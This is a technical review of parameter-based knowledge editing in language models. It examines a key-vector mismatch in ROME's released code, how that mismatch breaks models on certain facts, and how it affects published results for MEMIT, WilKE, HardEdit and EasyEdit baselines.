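ROME and MEMIT belong in the first row. So does r-ROME, because it corrects the size of each update but doesn't account for earlier edits. The logarithm in the second row comes from the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t.

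The third row shows a new method that keeps a running total of the keys and measures each correction against the original weights, so editing one fact at a time gives the same solution as editing them all together. The two solutions match exactly only when the edited layers do not depend on one another.

The linear bound assumes that corrections stay within a fixed limit. Once the weights begin to inflate, corrections grow along with them and no fixed limit applies, so the bound does not conflict with the exponential growth that Liu and colleagues observed.

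In tests of 10,000 edits made one at a time, editors that ignored earlier edits typically degraded within a few hundred edits, while those that protected past keys lasted for thousands. After all 10,000 edits, the third approach, applied to MEMIT's objective on Qwen3-8B, still had a 91.3% success rate on CounterFact. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits.

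r-ROME's 97.92% efficacy after 5,000 edits is not directly comparable with that 91.3%. Success here means that the new object is the model's most probable answer, while Gupta and colleagues required only that it be more probable than the old one.

Locality remains the weak point. On Qwen3-8B, 11.3% of unrelated prompts kept their original output after 1,000 edits, and 8.8% did after 10,000. A model can therefore keep its benchmark scores while many of its other answers change.

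Liu and colleagues' results are similar. Their fix rescales every new value to a typical length measured in the unedited model. On Llama3-8B, it postponed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. It also postponed the collapse of AlphaEdit, an editor that confines updates to directions in which stored keys have almost no component, from 4,000 edits to beyond 21,000. After 20,877 CounterFact edits on GPT-J with rescaling, efficacy was 98.73%, but locality had fallen from 83.71% to 60.75%, almost the same as r-ROME's after 5,000 edits.

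More demanding tests give lower scores. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) let edited models write free answers and had another language model judge them. On the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ROME produced the new fact in 36% of single-edit tests and 1% of sequential ones. AlphaEdit reached 46% in the sequential test. A retrieval method that supplies the new fact as text and leaves the weights unchanged reached 90%, but answered more slowly.

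## Which published findings does the flaw affect?

ROME's public code contained the key mismatch for about two years before anyone reported it. The standard editing scores did not reveal the problem because they are averaged over many edits, and disabling edits are too rare to change the averages noticeably. In Gupta and colleagues' single-edit runs on GPT-J, the fluency score, which falls when a model repeats itself, averaged 621.96 with the original code and 621.67 with r-ROME, even though some of the edits with the original code should have disabled the model.

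Locality is not the only score that can mislead for a single edit. Yang and colleagues also scored the Motion and Vanderbilt edits to GPT-2 XL on fluency and on consistency, the similarity between the model's text and a reference text:

| Edit | Locality | Consistency | Fluency | Perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of Motion: Apple → Microsoft | 1 | 69.08 | 612.29 | 6,274.74 | 54.6% |
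| Home of Vanderbilt University: Nashville → Toronto | 0 | 43.65 | 642.65 | 68.38 | 70.8% |

The model that the Motion edit broke scored better on consistency and locality, and only slightly worse on fluency. The locality test uses a few prompts that each need a short completion, so a model can pass it while being unable to write a paragraph.

The flaw went unnoticed because it rarely breaks a model, and for the same reason it hardly changes findings that average over separate edits. It matters much more for findings about long sequences of edits, where one disabling fact breaks the model for all later edits, and for studies of the disabling facts themselves.

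### WilKE: are these facts in another layer?

In February 2024, a month before *Rebuilding ROME*, Hu, Cao and colleagues described the same failures in *WilKE* but explained them differently. They concluded that the model stores these facts in layers other than the one ROME edits, so their method, WilKE, chooses a layer separately for each fact.

They had four pieces of evidence:

- **Sequential edits.** Over 1,024 edits with ROME, the norm of the edited matrix rose like a staircase, to hundreds of times its original value. Hu and colleagues called the slow growth "toxicity buildup" and the jumps "toxicity flash". The same facts caused jumps in any order, and also as single edits. Without those facts, the growth was smaller and smoother.
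- **Layer-by-layer edits.** They edited these facts at each layer in turn. ROME's usual layer (number 17 in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J, counting from zero) produced a huge change in the weights, while some other layers did not.
- **Causal mediation.** This is the type of analysis behind causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL, the MLPs that mattered for eight of the flash facts were all in the first five layers. For eight ordinary facts they were more scattered.
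- **Small keys.** At the usual layer, the keys of flash facts were smaller by several orders of magnitude. The corrections were not unusual enough to explain the jumps.

Hu and colleagues list eleven facts for GPT-2 XL and nine for GPT-J, with seven in common. All nine GPT-J facts and nine of the eleven GPT-2 XL facts have a one-word subject at the start of the prompt, as in "Nintendo is based in". The two exceptions are a prompt that mentions the Finnish town of Kalajoki near the end and one about the skier Thorleif Haug. Hu and colleagues chose the final list by hand, so these two may reflect a different kind of failure.

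The key mismatch could produce the same evidence, though this is an inference from separate experiments and neither group tested it. In GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens contract only after layer 8. If the prefixed and unprefixed keys still agree in the early layers, the flawed formula would do little harm there. Early layers would then look like the right place to edit even if they had no special role in storing the fact. However, the lack of contraction in those layers does not prove that the keys agree. Comparing the two keys directly at each layer would give better evidence.

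The contraction could also explain the causal mediation result. When "Germany" or "Nintendo" is the first word of the prompt, the MLPs past layer 8 receive nearly the same input for either, so the model has to recall anything about the word at that position in earlier layers. Hu and colleagues may be right about where recall happens, but the reason would be the word's position in the prompt rather than the fact being recalled. Repeating the analysis with random text before the prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

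Two existing results also favor the mismatch.

The layer that ROME usually edits can store the facts whose insertion had broken the models. When Yang and colleagues used the corrected formula and added a prefix at test time, every one of these edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J took effect at that layer.

Second, if small keys were enough to cause the failure, they should also have broken p-ROME. If k_e^o shrinks to a hundredth of its length, the numerator of p-ROME's formula shrinks by a factor of 100 and the denominator by 10,000, so the update grows a hundredfold. But Gupta and colleagues found that p-ROME's updates on GPT-J were orders of magnitude smaller than the original code's outsized ones, in a sample that should include some disabling facts. The difference in direction between the two keys therefore seems essential to the failure.

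Which keys does WilKE itself use? The paper does not settle this. It writes the update as the target output divided by the key, which is shorthand, since dividing by a vector does not define a unique matrix. WilKE's rule for choosing a layer is more explicit:

l* = argmin_l ‖ δ_l / (‖W_l‖ k_l) ‖

Here δ_l is the correction needed at layer l, and k_l is the key there. The rule avoids layers where the key is very small. If WilKE applies ROME's released formula at the layer it chooses, it may succeed largely by avoiding the layers where the mismatch does damage.

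This affects how to read the claimed improvements of 46.2% and 67.8%. Hu and colleagues made 1,024 edits and followed each with a second edit that restored the old answer. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of five measures, including how much the model retains:

| Model | ROME | MEMIT | WilKE | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.3 | 13.2 | 19.3 | 46.2%, over MEMIT |
| GPT-J | 8.7 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 67.8%, over ROME |

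WilKE's 67.8% gain is over a version of ROME that predates the correction, so much of it may come from the flaw. Its 46.2% gain is over MEMIT and does not depend on ROME's score. A comparison with r-ROME would show how much choosing a layer helps once the formula is right. WilKE's own scores are also low, and its performance still declined as edits accumulated.

### Hard facts also defeat other editors

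Yang and colleagues built the HardEdit test set to be difficult for editing methods. They showed GPT-3.5 examples of disabling facts and asked for more, with a common one-word subject at the start of each prompt. They ran ROME on GPT-2 XL with each of the 1,392 distinct items this produced and kept the 469 that pushed perplexity above 1,000.

The flawed code therefore determined which items went into the HardEdit dataset. About a third of the candidates broke the model, compared with 0.35% of the items in CounterFact. When used to test single edits with ROME, HardEdit mainly detects the key mismatch, so a high failure rate on it is weak evidence of how often ordinary edits fail.

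But other editors fail on hard facts too. Yang and colleagues made 107 edits in a row using the disabling facts from CounterFact, then repeated the test with 107 ordinary facts. These are the final perplexities for Llama2-7b, which started at 37.25:

| Editor | Ordinary facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2,170 | 2,120 |
| MEND | 44,600 | 40,700 |
| ROME | 37.5 | 1.19 × 10¹¹ |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 68,500 |

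Fine-tuning and MEND did about as badly on the ordinary facts as on the hard ones, so their problem is with sequential editing in general. ROME was almost unaffected by the ordinary facts. MEMIT is puzzling because, like ROME, it did far worse on the hard facts, yet Gupta and colleagues had found no single MEMIT edit that disabled a model.

MEMIT's formula explains why single edits are safe. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, balance the new facts against the stored ones instead of forcing the new value exactly. For one fact at one layer, with correction r and key k, their update reduces to

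**Δ = r kᵀ C⁻¹ / (λ + kᵀ C⁻¹ k)**

The positive number λ sets how strongly the update protects stored facts. MEMIT's released code measures the correction on the bare prompt, as ROME's does, but uses the prefixed key everywhere else in this formula. The denominator therefore contains the same key twice and cannot fall below λ. MEMIT's code still mixes the two keys, but it avoids the division that makes ROME's updates explode.

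MEMIT should instead share r-ROME's weakness, where the new fact fails to appear on the bare prompt. This fits the results on GPT-2 XL, where Yang and colleagues saw no collapse but only 23 of the 107 hard edits succeeded. Most of those successes could be facts that are ordinary for GPT-2 XL, since 21 of the 107 were hard only for Llama2-7b. On HardEdit, MEMIT's success rate was about 1.28%.

This does not explain why MEMIT eventually destroyed Llama2-7b. Hu and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers partly hides the jumps without removing their cause, but neither group isolated the cause of the model's failure.

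A single edit with KN, an older method that changes individual neurons it associates with a fact, also frequently broke all three models when Yang and colleagues tested it on the first thousand CounterFact facts. KN does not use ROME's formula, so it must fail for another reason.

### Why zsRE showed no disabling edits

The final version of *Rebuilding ROME* omits the finding that zsRE produced no disabling edits, but the difference from CounterFact is too large to be chance. Yang and colleagues tested 10,000 zsRE records and found no anomalies. At CounterFact's rates, they would have expected about 35 collapses in GPT-2 XL and 39 in GPT-J.

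The formula helps narrow down the three dataset differences that Gupta and colleagues listed. The denominator, k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e^o, depends on the prompt, the subject and the prefixes, but not on the new answer. A false or single-token answer can therefore change the correction in the numerator, but it cannot make the denominator small.

The best remaining explanation for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J is the position of the subject in the prompt. For example, the question "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?", from EasyEdit's guide, puts the subject in the middle.

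Rewording the same facts would test this explanation. "Which continent is France part of?" should be safe to edit, while a zsRE fact reworded to begin with a one-token subject should often break the model. If both predictions hold, the zsRE result is not evidence about whether true facts are safer to edit than false ones.

### Which version of ROME do researchers run?

Many researchers run ROME through EasyEdit rather than the original code. In spring 2024, Akshat Gupta asked EasyEdit's maintainers to add r-ROME, in a request titled *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*. The maintainers agreed. Gupta's team submitted the code, but the maintainers postponed the work until after a conference deadline in late May.

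By March 2025, the documentation for zjunlp's *EasyEdit* (2023) listed r-ROME separately from ROME, so users have to select r-ROME by name to get the correction. In a copy of EasyEdit's ROME module stored in November 2025, the *compute_v* function still mixes the two keys. The copy may be older than its storage date, but it is consistent with the documentation, which lists the two methods separately.

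In November 2024, EasyEdit's maintainers announced that they had corrected "computational bugs" in ROME and MEMIT and updated the results in a survey of editing methods. These fixes are easy to confuse with r-ROME, but the later copy of the code suggests that they did not remove the mismatch between key vectors.

The corrected code has also attracted little attention on its own. Gupta and colleagues' repository had 11 stars and one fork in one snapshot, whereas zjunlp's repository had 1,610 stars in July 2024. Stars are only a rough measure of use.

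A table that lists "ROME" as a baseline therefore does not show which formula produced the numbers. Unless a paper names r-ROME or identifies its code, the original formula is the safer assumption. How much this matters depends on the model, the dataset and the number of edits. The known disabling facts give the chance that a random sample from CounterFact contains at least one:

| Model | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 2,000 edits |
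|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Llama2-7b | 9% | 62% | 87% |

A ROME baseline that collapses after 1,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J is therefore weak evidence against the published method. The same collapse in Llama3-8b or Mistral-7b would be harder to attribute to the mismatch, because none of the known disabling facts breaks either model when its start token is in place. However, Yang and colleagues did not search all of CounterFact for facts that disable these two models, so others may exist.

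### Objections that no code repair can answer

r-ROME corrects how ROME writes a fact into a layer. Whether causal tracing finds the right layer is a separate question. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing results with the success of edits at different layers. They found almost no relationship. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact, and knowing which layer an edit used predicted its success far better than the tracing result did.

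This challenges the reasoning behind ROME, though not the fact that its edits can work. It also weakens the argument for WilKE. Even if a model recalls "Germany" in its first few layers, that would not show that those layers are the best ones to edit.

Tracing is also less precise than talk of a single layer suggests. *But is it really in Rome* points out that a common implementation restores ten layers at a time, so its results point to a group of neighboring MLPs rather than just one.

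Other critics question whether the standard tests measure successful editing. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, examined tests that use teacher forcing. These tests give the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer when scoring each next token, and they stop at the correct length, so the model never has to produce the whole answer by itself. With more realistic tests, the average success rate of single edits was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work. EasyEdit added the new evaluation in March 2025 but kept the old one as an option.

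That is close to the 36% that Ren and colleagues found for single ROME edits. The key mismatch disables far too few facts to explain a shortfall that large.
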